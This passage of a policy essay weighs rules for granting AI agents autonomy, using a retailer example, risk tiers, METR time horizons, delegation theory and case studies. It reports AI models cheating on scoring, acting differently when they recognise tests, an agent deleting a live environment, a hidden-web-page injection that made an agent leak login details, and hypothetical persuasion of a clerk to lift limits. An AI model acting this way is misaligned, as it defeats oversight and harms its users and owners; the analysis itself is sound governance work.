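Another approach is to estimate the harm directly. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It recommends tiers that combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity. In its example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable, while for a minor harm the line might fall between 85% and 95%.

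Capability is only one input to such an estimate. The others include who might misuse the system, what they could do with it and whether its safeguards would hold. An unchanged model can move up a tier if someone discovers a new way around its safeguards, or down if its owner adds effective protections. The retailer would get credit for a $50 payment limit, even though the limit doesn't affect the count of properties.

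Because thresholds are uncertain, Caputo and colleagues would also add a safety buffer, so that a system just below a threshold goes into the higher tier. The buffer would be larger where measurements are less reliable and where the possible harm is greater. A car whose estimated risk was just below the limit would face the stricter requirements.

But risk estimates are weakest where supporters of the restrictive rule most need them. Cybersecurity has a long record of incidents, so analysts can roughly quantify the risk of an attack. Loss of control over a highly capable AI system has no comparable record, and Caputo and colleagues say its severity is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. For risks that can't be quantified, they recommend basing tiers on scenarios or, if that fails too, on capability. A regulator who rejects capability as a substitute for risk could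 therefore still have to rely on it for the most serious risk.

### A ban on full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue for restricting autonomy however capable the system is. They define five levels by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. At the first level, the program only displays what the model writes. At the second, the model chooses between two paths; at the third, it picks a tool and how to use it; at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop; and at the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

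Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on three premises. The first is that giving a system more control increases the risks. They examined 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and found that for most of them the risk grew with autonomy. For example, an inaccurate model that only answers questions gives a wrong answer, but one that takes many steps can compound its mistakes. The second premise is that people can get the benefits from semi-autonomous systems. They accept that more autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient, but find no clear benefit in full autonomy. The third is that a human check can prevent a catastrophe. In 1980, US computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

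The first premise is fairly convincing, as long as the system's abilities and access stay the same. The second was easier to defend in early 2025, before coding agents that write and run programs became ordinary products. Whether those products count as fully autonomous depends on which of the paper's definitions you use. Its table of levels puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top, while its text defines full autonomy as doing so "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that writes code inside a sealed test environment meets the table's definition but not the text's. A ban based on the text's definition would be much easier to justify, since it would still let programmers use an agent that cannot reach anything important.

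The refund program is also near the bottom of this scale, because its programmers wrote both paths it can take. Mitchell and colleagues would restrict what a system can decide for itself, which is different from how long it runs without supervision.

### Intelligence without goals

Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act, and goals that direct the action. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would be highly intelligent but have very little ability to act and no goals. It would explain the world and estimate probabilities without trying to change anything.

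The design has two parts. A world model generates theories to explain the data and weighs them by how well they fit. An inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and colleagues want it to estimate whether a statement is true, whereas a language model trained on human text learns to predict what a person would say, which is sometimes a lie.

The safety argument is that each question has one correct probability, given the theories and the data, so a perfectly trained system would have no freedom to choose an answer that served its own purposes. More computing power should bring a real system closer to that answer, so a more capable system would be safer. To keep a forecast from influencing the event it predicts, users could ask what would happen in a world where the system didn't exist.

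A Scientist AI could also supervise agents. Suppose the retailer's general agent proposes to pay an invoice, and the Scientist AI estimates a 4% chance that the invoice is forged. If the retailer accepts a risk of no more than 1%, its software blocks the payment. This supervisor would probably be in tier 2 under the Future of Life Institute's tests, because it would be general and intelligent but not autonomous.

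The proposal depends on premises that nobody has yet confirmed at scale. A real network only approximates the ideal answer, so its errors have to be harmless, or at least not point towards a goal. Developers also have to find the system useful enough to build instead of an agent. In July 2026, LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, published a mathematical safety framework by a team led by Yoshua Bengio. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the aim as honest prediction by a system with no goals of its own. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique, argues that the approach would run into the same kinds of alignment failure as agents, and that the method for building it has practical and theoretical problems.

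### Why tools become agents

The idea of powerful AI that only gives advice is older than language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then shows the user that action, its likely consequences and some alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it finds a good route but leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought that even very advanced AI might work as a tool, and that this would make it much safer.

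The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that competition would turn tools into agents. He argued that a person who has to read and approve each suggestion is slow and expensive, so a company that removes the person can beat one that doesn't. He also argued that acting helps a system become more intelligent, because an agent can choose which experiment to run, which data to look at and which calculation deserves more time, while a tool can use only what people give it. If he is right, a rule that permits only tools has to work against both commercial pressure and technical progress.

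Events since 2025 mostly support the economic half of this reply. Companies first sold large language models as assistants that wrote text for people to use, then connected much the same models to browsers, files and payment systems. Many customers have since dropped approvals they used to require. There is also some support for the technical half, since AI systems now improve at tasks such as coding by trying things and seeing what works. But the trend can reverse, and some firms have already become more cautious about automated software changes.

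Bengio and colleagues admit that somebody could turn a Scientist AI into an agent. A user, or a short program in the user's place, could repeatedly ask it what to do to achieve a goal, carry out the answer and report what happened. The system would still have no goals, but the system and program together would pursue one. They conclude that safety also depends on law, security and who has access. Karnofsky's distinction is still useful, but it describes how people set up a system more than what the system is.

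### Limiting power instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that this debate pays too much attention to intelligence and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Their essay on AI as "normal technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, describes a causal chain in which growing capability gives AI systems more power, which leads to a loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can break the first link, so they try to make powerful systems share human aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will keep growing, but they would break the first link by keeping capable systems from gaining dangerous power.

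Narayanan and Kapoor borrow most of their methods from existing engineering. Security staff give each program only the access it needs. Circuit breakers stop a system when it crosses a safety limit, and designers can make its actions reversible. At the retailer, this would mean a separate payment tool with a firm limit, automatic alerts for unusual transfers and no access to the customer database beyond the order in question. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every decision, because they expect that person to start approving decisions without checking them, or the company to lose business to a less careful competitor.

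They also expect markets to reward control, at least with some help from regulators. Among driverless car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise expanded aggressively and lost its licence. But it is easy to see who is responsible for a car crash, and they acknowledge that social media companies had weaker reasons to be careful because it is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. If an agent gives slightly bad advice to millions of people, the harm may also be hard to trace.

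Those who favor restricting autonomy reply that a capable system may gain power that nobody meant to give it. Aguirre describes how this could happen without the AI rebelling. A chief executive whose competitors use faster AI advisers has to use one too. Its advice is consistently good, and eventually the executive's job is to click "yes, go ahead". The executive would hand over power voluntarily at each step but would still find it hard to take back.

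A system might also get around its limits. Bengio and colleagues point out that even an AI confined to an isolated computer can affect the world through the people who read what it writes. If the retailer's agent can't pay more than $50, it could write to a clerk with a plausible reason for raising the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't become much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. That is only partly reassuring, because the clerk may think the job requires raising the limit.

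Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is better when a system can't defeat its controls, which probably covers most uses in an ordinary firm. It is less secure when the system can find flaws in software or mislead its supervisors. Capability is then a good reason for restriction, but the relevant capability is much more specific than general intelligence. Driving better than any human doesn't make a car more able to disable its own brakes. A general agent with mediocre office skills, however, could be dangerous if it were an excellent hacker.

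## Whether capability predicts safe unsupervised action

Premise 3 of the argument for staging links capability to safety. A capability grade measures whether a system can do a task at all. For the premise to hold, the grade must also predict how reliably the system succeeds over many attempts, whether it notices that it is about to fail, whether it is aligned, and how much damage a failure could do.

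### What an approval is worth

Suppose a clerk's approval at the online retailer costs $2 a task and catches 80% of bad actions. The refund program makes a $50 mistake in 2% of tasks, so without approval it loses an average of $1 a task. Approval would save $0.80 of that but cost $2, so the retailer should let the program run alone.

The general agent makes a $50 mistake in only 0.5% of tasks, which costs $0.25 a task on average. But once in 100,000 tasks it does something that costs $1 million, such as emailing the whole customer database to a stranger. That adds $10, for an expected loss of $10.25 a task. A clerk's approval would save $8.20 a task, about four times its cost. Of the two systems, only the general agent needs a clerk, even though it makes a quarter as many everyday mistakes as the refund program.

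The retailer could also limit the agent's access so that its worst failure costs $10,000. The rare failure then adds $0.10 a task and approval saves $0.28, so the agent can run alone too. With these numbers, approval pays for itself only if the worst failure costs more than $225,000.

| System | Expected loss per task without approval | Share of bad actions the clerk catches | Approval saves | Worth $2? |
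|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund program | $1.00 | 80% | $0.80 | No |
| General agent, worst failure $1 million | $10.25 | 80% | $8.20 | Yes |
| General agent, worst failure $10,000 | $0.35 | 80% | $0.28 | No |
| General agent, worst failure $1 million, inattentive clerk | $10.25 | 10% | About $1 | No |

In the last row, the clerk has stopped reading and catches only 10% of bad actions. Approval is again not worth $2, but the agent isn't ready to work alone, because it would still lose $10.25 a task. The retailer should limit the agent's access or get the clerk to pay attention. Emanuel's argument for removing doctors' checks likewise leaves open whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

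Averages also hide the difference between one loss of $1 million, which might bankrupt the retailer, and 20,000 losses of $50.

The serious failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is the hardest number to obtain. By the usual rule of thumb, the retailer would need about 300,000 tasks without a serious failure to be reasonably confident that the rate was no higher. At 200 complaints a day, that would take about four years, and the retailer would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Finding the most the agent could pay would take only an afternoon, because the retailer can check the payment tool's settings.

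### Longer tasks and higher standards

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, updates as it tests new models. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. Its 80% horizon is defined the same way. Neither figure measures how long an agent can run unattended.

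The curve can take this form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- t is how long the task takes a person.
- h is the agent's 50% horizon.
- β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours, which makes β equal to 1. On the same curve, it has a 99% chance of success only on tasks that take a person about 10 minutes, and a 99.9% chance only on tasks that take about one minute. At the retailer, 80% reliability would mean 40 failures among the day's 200 complaints, so a manager would care far more about the agent's 99% horizon than its 50% horizon.

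Those last two figures are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at stricter standards to grow at a similar pace to those it measures.

That pace has been very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a 50% horizon of about 30 seconds, and that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving METR with few that it reliably failed. METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable. A chart reproduced in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from the spring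 of 2026, at about 4 hours.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond that. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

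METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker where the work needed judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful.

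OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. Success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs a finished model. Some work that looked complete contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

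Naam uses these records to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. By his estimate, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The comparison isn't quite fair, because METR times people new to the project, and an insider may do the same task up to ten times faster. Naam allows for that and still finds gaps of 33 and 41 times. His OpenAI figure also includes an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests, which nobody can make precisely. Even so, a retailer that expected "4 hours at 80%" on its own complaints would probably be disappointed.

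Good evidence supports part of premise 3. On tasks of a given kind and length, more capable models fail much less often. The evidence is much weaker across different kinds of work. In Hong's November test, the two models at the top of Epoch AI's own capability index were among those that fell short of the institute's employee standard.

METR's results also show that an average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An owner who could identify the tasks the agent always gets right could safely let it do them, and identifying them would be easier if the agent could do so too.

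### Guessing instead of asking

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the facts to answer. It divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions that the model failed to answer correctly, including those where it responded that it didn't know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

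Overall capability doesn't explain this order. Carbon came first in the firm's general ranking in October, nine points above Argon, but guessed nearly three times as often. Astra was second in November and guessed more than either.

When models differ this much in how often they guess, the less knowledgeable one can be safer to leave unsupervised. An agent that knew the answers to 60 of every 100 customers' questions would get a higher capability grade than one that knew 50. But if the first agent guessed on 59% of the questions it didn't know the answer to, it would misinform about 24 customers. If the second guessed on only 4% of the questions it didn't know, it would misinform 2 customers and pass the other 48 to a clerk.

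A factual quiz is only indirect evidence of how a model will act. A model that guesses the date of a battle might still hold off on paying an unclear invoice, particularly if its developer trained it to ask first. The firm also ran the models at different effort settings, so small differences between them mean little, but settings alone are unlikely to explain a gap between 4% and 59%.

An agent also has to recognise whether it is allowed to do something, as well as know how to do it. In an example from *ARC*, a care-home resident asks a robot for insulin. The robot may know where the insulin is and how to deliver it, but it should refuse, tell a nurse and record the request. *ARC* also cites a Google DeepMind test of whether models respect the physical limits of a particular robot, such as how much force it may use. Every leading model in the test, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, broke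 the limits at least 30% of the time. Later models may do better, but these 2025 models were already strong at general reasoning.

### Success by the wrong route

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same standard software. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, but more than 270 hours, far beyond what the test can measure, if it counted them as successes.

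A high score can thus reflect both ability and a tendency to exploit the scoring. If the retailer's agent marked complaints as resolved without answering them, a manager who checked only the number marked resolved would think it had earned more autonomy.

Developers try to prevent this with alignment training, which rewards a model for behaving as they intend or gives it examples of good conduct. Evidence is mixed on how far such training carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models in several ways and tested them in fictional dilemmas. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

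Kutasov and colleagues also trained on cases like those in the test. Scores on that test improved, but separate audits found no improvement. A developer could therefore publish an excellent safety score that was a poor guide to how its model would behave in actual use.

Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues show that some training carries over, which is compatible with Lindsey's claim that it often doesn't. The problem affects general agents most, because their owners bought them for situations that nobody listed in advance. Such an agent may be able to handle a new kind of complaint even though its alignment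 training doesn't carry over to it.

Attackers can also redirect an agent whose own aims are fine. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes a case in which someone hid instructions in a web page. An AI agent reading the page for its user followed them and sent the user's login details to an outside server. An error rate measured on ordinary customers' letters would not include such attacks. A fraudster who finds a letter that works can send it a thousand times, so a failure that would occur by chance in one letter in 100,000 can become common.

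### Two expensive mistakes

Of these factors, possible damage depends least on whether an AI system is narrow or general. On 1 August 2012, an order router caused damage at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, even though it had no general ability. The router split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against Knight, the firm was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on an old trading function, which was still on the eighth server. When orders with that signal arrived there, the old function started trading. It should have stopped once it had filled each customer's order, but years earlier Knight had moved the part that counted the filled shares, so it kept trading.

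While handling 212 small customer orders, the router sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with billions of dollars of shares it didn't want, and lost more than $460 million getting rid of them. Its staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which switched on the old function there too. The account holding the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop trading.

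Knight had already chosen a limit that would have prevented nearly all of the loss if it had worked. Neither the router's predictable scope nor a capability grade would have given any warning.

The example on the general side is smaller and disputed. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers use. The Standard, citing a Financial Times story, reports that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but that it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than they should have been.

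Amazon rejects this account. It attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. Amazon says the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. An Amazon spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it takes any action. The Decoder reports that Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe the same event as a 13-hour regional outage, which sounds much bigger than an interruption to one cost-tracking tool.

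Neither account is ideal, since Amazon sells Kiro and the Financial Times relied on unnamed employees. But they conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon's statement doesn't address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. If it did, Kiro made a bad decision and its permissions allowed the deletion. An engineer with the same access could also have deleted the environment, though an experienced one might have hesitated to do that to a live system. Afterwards, Amazon made a colleague's review mandatory for access to live systems, which is a reasonable fix under either account and doesn't depend on how capable the agent is.

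The router lost more in a minute than most firms could lose in a year of badly handled refunds, so being narrow doesn't make a system safe to leave alone. One incident on each side is too few to tell which kind of system fails more often.

### How much discretion to give an agent

Economists have long studied a similar problem with human agents. A manager has to decide how much freedom to give someone who knows more about a case but may want something slightly different. Bengt Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984) analyses a situation where the manager can limit the agent's choices but doesn't pay the agent according to results. In the standard version of this model, the manager should give the agent more discretion the closer their aims are. Political scientists call this the ally principle.

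Suppose the right refund for a complaint is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. The agent can tell the right amount from the letter, but its developer rewarded it for happy customers, so it prefers to pay b dollars too much. The manager knows only the range. She measures her loss by the square of the error, so a $20 mistake is four times as bad as a $10 one.

If the agent decides freely, it always overpays by b, and the loss is b². If the manager ignores the agent and pays everyone $50, the average loss is 100²/12, or about 833. She can also let the agent decide up to a cap, and the best cap is $100 − b as long as b is no more than $50.

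| Agent overpays by | Loss if it decides freely | Best cap | Loss with that cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| $10 | 100 | $90 | 87 |
| $30 | 900 | $70 | 540 |
| $50 | 2,500 | $50 | 833 |

The cap falls as the agent's aims move away from the manager's. At a bias of $50, the cap is $50 and the agent always prefers to pay at least that much, so it has no discretion left.

The more an agent knows that its manager doesn't, the more disagreement the manager should tolerate. Her loss of 833 comes from not having read the letter. If the right refund could be anything up to $200, her loss from ignoring the agent would be about 3,333, and letting it decide would be better even if it had a bias of $50. This is the best theoretical argument for the permissive rule, and a reason to expect firms to rationally give capable agents more freedom even when alignment is imperfect.

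A manager who asks the agent for a recommendation and then decides herself can do worse than if she had delegated the decision, as Wouter Dessein showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). An agent that expects her to correct for its bias will exaggerate, and she will discount what it tells her, until she can trust only a vague message such as "small refund" or "large refund". With a bias of $10, her average loss would be about 308, compared with 100 if she let the agent decide. The result assumes that she can't read the customer's complaint herself. It is therefore an argument against having a clerk approve refunds from the agent's summary alone, and a reason to show the clerk the complaint.

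The model leaves out two things that matter a lot for AI. One is uncertainty about the size of the bias, which the model assumes the manager knows. Suppose instead there is a 90% chance that the agent has no bias and a 10% chance that it overpays by $100. The average bias is still $10, but the expected loss from letting the agent decide freely is 1,000 instead of 100, which is worse than ignoring the agent. Uncertainty about alignment therefore raises the expected loss by itself, even if the agent turns out to be well aligned. A $100 cap would reduce the expected loss to about 333 and would cause no loss if the agent were unbiased.

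The model also leaves out any action except choosing a refund, so more knowledge can only help the agent find the right amount. A general agent's knowledge may also help it find actions that the manager didn't know were possible, so greater capability can increase both the value of delegating and the possible damage. The ally principle still applies, but the manager needs evidence about the agent's aims, which a test of skill doesn't provide.

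### What a grade can predict

Premise 3 holds in a narrower form. Results on tasks similar to the job predict how often a system will make ordinary mistakes at that job, but they are much less useful for predicting rare failures. Guessing and alignment each need their own tests, and Morris and colleagues' claim that capability "unlocks" autonomy gives them too little weight. How much damage a system can do depends mainly on what its owner has connected it to, although a more capable agent can do more harm with the same access.

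This matters most when a firm upgrades its model. Suppose a new version halves the general agent's everyday errors but doubles the rate of its million-dollar failure. The retailer would soon notice the drop in everyday errors, but might not discover the higher failure rate for years. Its expected loss would have risen from $10.25 to about $20.13 a task. If the retailer had limited the worst failure to $10,000, the same upgrade would have reduced the expected loss slightly, from $0.35 to about $0.33 a task.

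## What happens when autonomy is raised in steps

Suppose the retailer's clerk has reviewed the general agent's proposed payments for five months and approved every one without correction. The manager now wants to let the agent pay customers without the clerk's approval. Premise 4 of the argument for staging is that experience with a system at one level of autonomy is evidence about how it would act at the next. Five months without a correction are some evidence, but much weaker evidence if the developer replaced the model in the fourth month or the clerk stopped reading the proposals in the second.

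### Promotion and demotion for a robot

Few proposals specify how much experience an AI system needs before it gets more autonomy. *ARC*, which the company Wybe Labs published in September 2026, does so for robots. A robot gets autonomy for one kind of task at one site. The levels run from A0, where a person operates the robot remotely, to A5, where it works with no supervision and no set limits. No robot can reach A5 yet because Wybe Labs thinks the available evidence can't justify it.

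In the paper's example, a robot delivers meals in a care home. It starts at A2, where staff supervise its work. To reach A3, where it works more independently under set conditions, it has to meet four requirements:

- It has worked at least 400 supervised hours on that task at that site.
- Staff have had to intervene because of its behaviour no more than 0.25 times per 100 hours.
- It has followed the fallback procedure correctly at least 98% of the time.
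- It has no unresolved incident that caused an injury or came close to causing one.

When the robot meets a situation it can't handle, its fallback procedure is to secure whatever it is holding, announce what is happening, move to a safe position, notify the person responsible and wait. If it gets through the situation by luck instead, that counts against it.

If the robot stops meeting its conditions, it automatically loses its earned status and drops one level. A minor injury or a near miss suspends its authorisation, and an injury that needs treatment ends it. Automatic demotion is sensible because a manager who has come to rely on the robot has a reason to put off demoting it. But the same manager also has a reason to log an intervention as the resident's fault, in which case the automatic rule doesn't apply.

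Wybe Labs describes its thresholds as untested proposals, and they are quite loose. The limit on interventions allows exactly one in 400 hours. If interventions occur at random, a robot that needs them twice as often as the limit allows still has about a 41% chance of passing, and one that needs them exactly as often as allowed will fail about a quarter of the time. The 98% requirement is also hard to check. To be reasonably sure that a robot meets it, staff would have to see it correctly handle about 150 problems in a row. A meal robot may not run into that many in 400 hours, so staff would probably have to stage some.

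### How many clean trials are enough

These figures come from a simple piece of probability. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

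| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Days at 200 a day, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 150 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 1,500 |

At 200 payments a day, the clerk's five clean months cover about 30,000 payments, so the retailer can be reasonably confident that the agent makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000. But an agent has to be much better than that standard to be likely to pass the test. An agent that makes exactly one mistake in 10,000 payments on average has only a 5% chance of making none in 30,000, while one that averages one in 100,000 has a 74% chance.

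Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. Road crashes kill about 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

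That is the minimum, since it assumes no deaths. If the cars were about as safe as people and a regulator wanted to estimate their death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. The estimate would also require about 96 deaths, because its precision depends on the number of deaths. Injuries are far more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to compare injury rates. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other methods besides test-driving to prove safety.

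Assuming that trials are independent also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The cars in a fleet may all run the same software, so if one misreads a kind of road sign, they all do. A hundred cars that pass the same school every day provide much less evidence than a hundred cars that drive the same number of miles on different routes.

### When a record no longer applies

A new model version is, strictly speaking, a new system with no record. The retailer might reasonably give the old version's trials partial credit, since developers usually keep most of what worked. If it counts each old payment as a tenth of a trial, 30,000 clean payments become 3,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. But the tenth is a guess. Knight Capital's router had a long history of ordinary trading, and that history stopped being relevant the morning the new code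 went live.

*ARC* caps a robot's autonomy according to how it learns. A robot whose behaviour changes only through updates that someone has tested first can reach A4. One that keeps learning on the job can't go above A3, and one that learns from a whole fleet usually can't go above A2. The caps are blunt, but they account for the fact that a robot may behave quite differently after a month of learning.

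New operating limits cause a similar problem. If the retailer raises the agent's refund limit from $50 to $500, it will attract more ambitious fraudsters, and the agent's success with small refunds is little evidence of how it will deal with them. *ARC* doesn't let experience in a factory count towards autonomy in a care home, or experience in a care home towards autonomy in a private house. That is stricter than most employers are with people, but a private house has no trained staff to notice when something goes wrong.

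Removing approvals changes the agent's job, even if the model and its limits stay the same. While a clerk checks each step, a wrong customer name is caught at the first one, so the supervised record doesn't show the later mistakes it could cause. Once the agent works alone, the same error may lead it to look up the wrong order, pay the wrong person and email them about another customer's complaint.

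The hardest case is a system that behaves differently when it thinks someone is checking. Casper and colleagues reported that some leading models can recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. If the general agent followed the rules perfectly whenever it expected a clerk to read its work, the retailer would learn nothing about its unsupervised behaviour from 30,000 supervised payments. The retailer could instead let the agent finish its work and then pick a random 10% to review, so the agent couldn't predict which payments would be checked. At 20 reviews a day, the retailer would need about 150 days to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that occurs once in 1,000 payments. By then, the agent would have made around 30 faulty payments.

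### California's permit steps

Driverless cars are the longest trial so far of raising a narrow system's autonomy in steps. In California, a company tests its cars first with a safety driver and then without one before offering them to the public. Under new rules that took effect in stages from April 2026, companies must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They also need a safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operations.

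If a car drives 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the rule of three shows only that its injury crash rate is below 60 per million miles. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about 3.8 per million miles. A car ten times as dangerous as those drivers would still have about a 15% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. In the first phase, the safety driver would also prevent some crashes. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that California will be the only state to require a set number of test miles, despite the statistical research. The mileage rule can screen out very dangerous cars, but most of the evidence that a car is safe has to come from the safety case.

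The rules that apply after a company gets a permit may matter more. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, speed, locations or driving in bad weather, so it no longer has to choose between a warning and a full suspension. Police can also report a car's traffic violations. Sidley explains that the company then has 72 hours to notify the DMV, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger to others.

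The best-known demotion under the older rules was that of Cruise, owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the car braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

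A driver should pull over after most collisions. The car needed to recognise a case in which pulling over was the worst thing to do, and that case is so rare that nobody could have expected 50,000 test miles to reveal it.

Cruise met officials the day after the crash. The California DMV says the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023) reported that Cruise disputed this and said it had shared the full video. In 2024, Cruise admitted to US prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash with a federal regulator, and paid a fine.

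On 24 October, the DMV indefinitely suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so it was effectively back at the first step. The crash had happened under the permit for carrying the public, but the DMV reasoned that the test cars might react to an injured pedestrian in the same way. A staging scheme needs to allow lower levels to be suspended after a failure at a high level, since the failure can reveal a fault that was also present at those lower levels.

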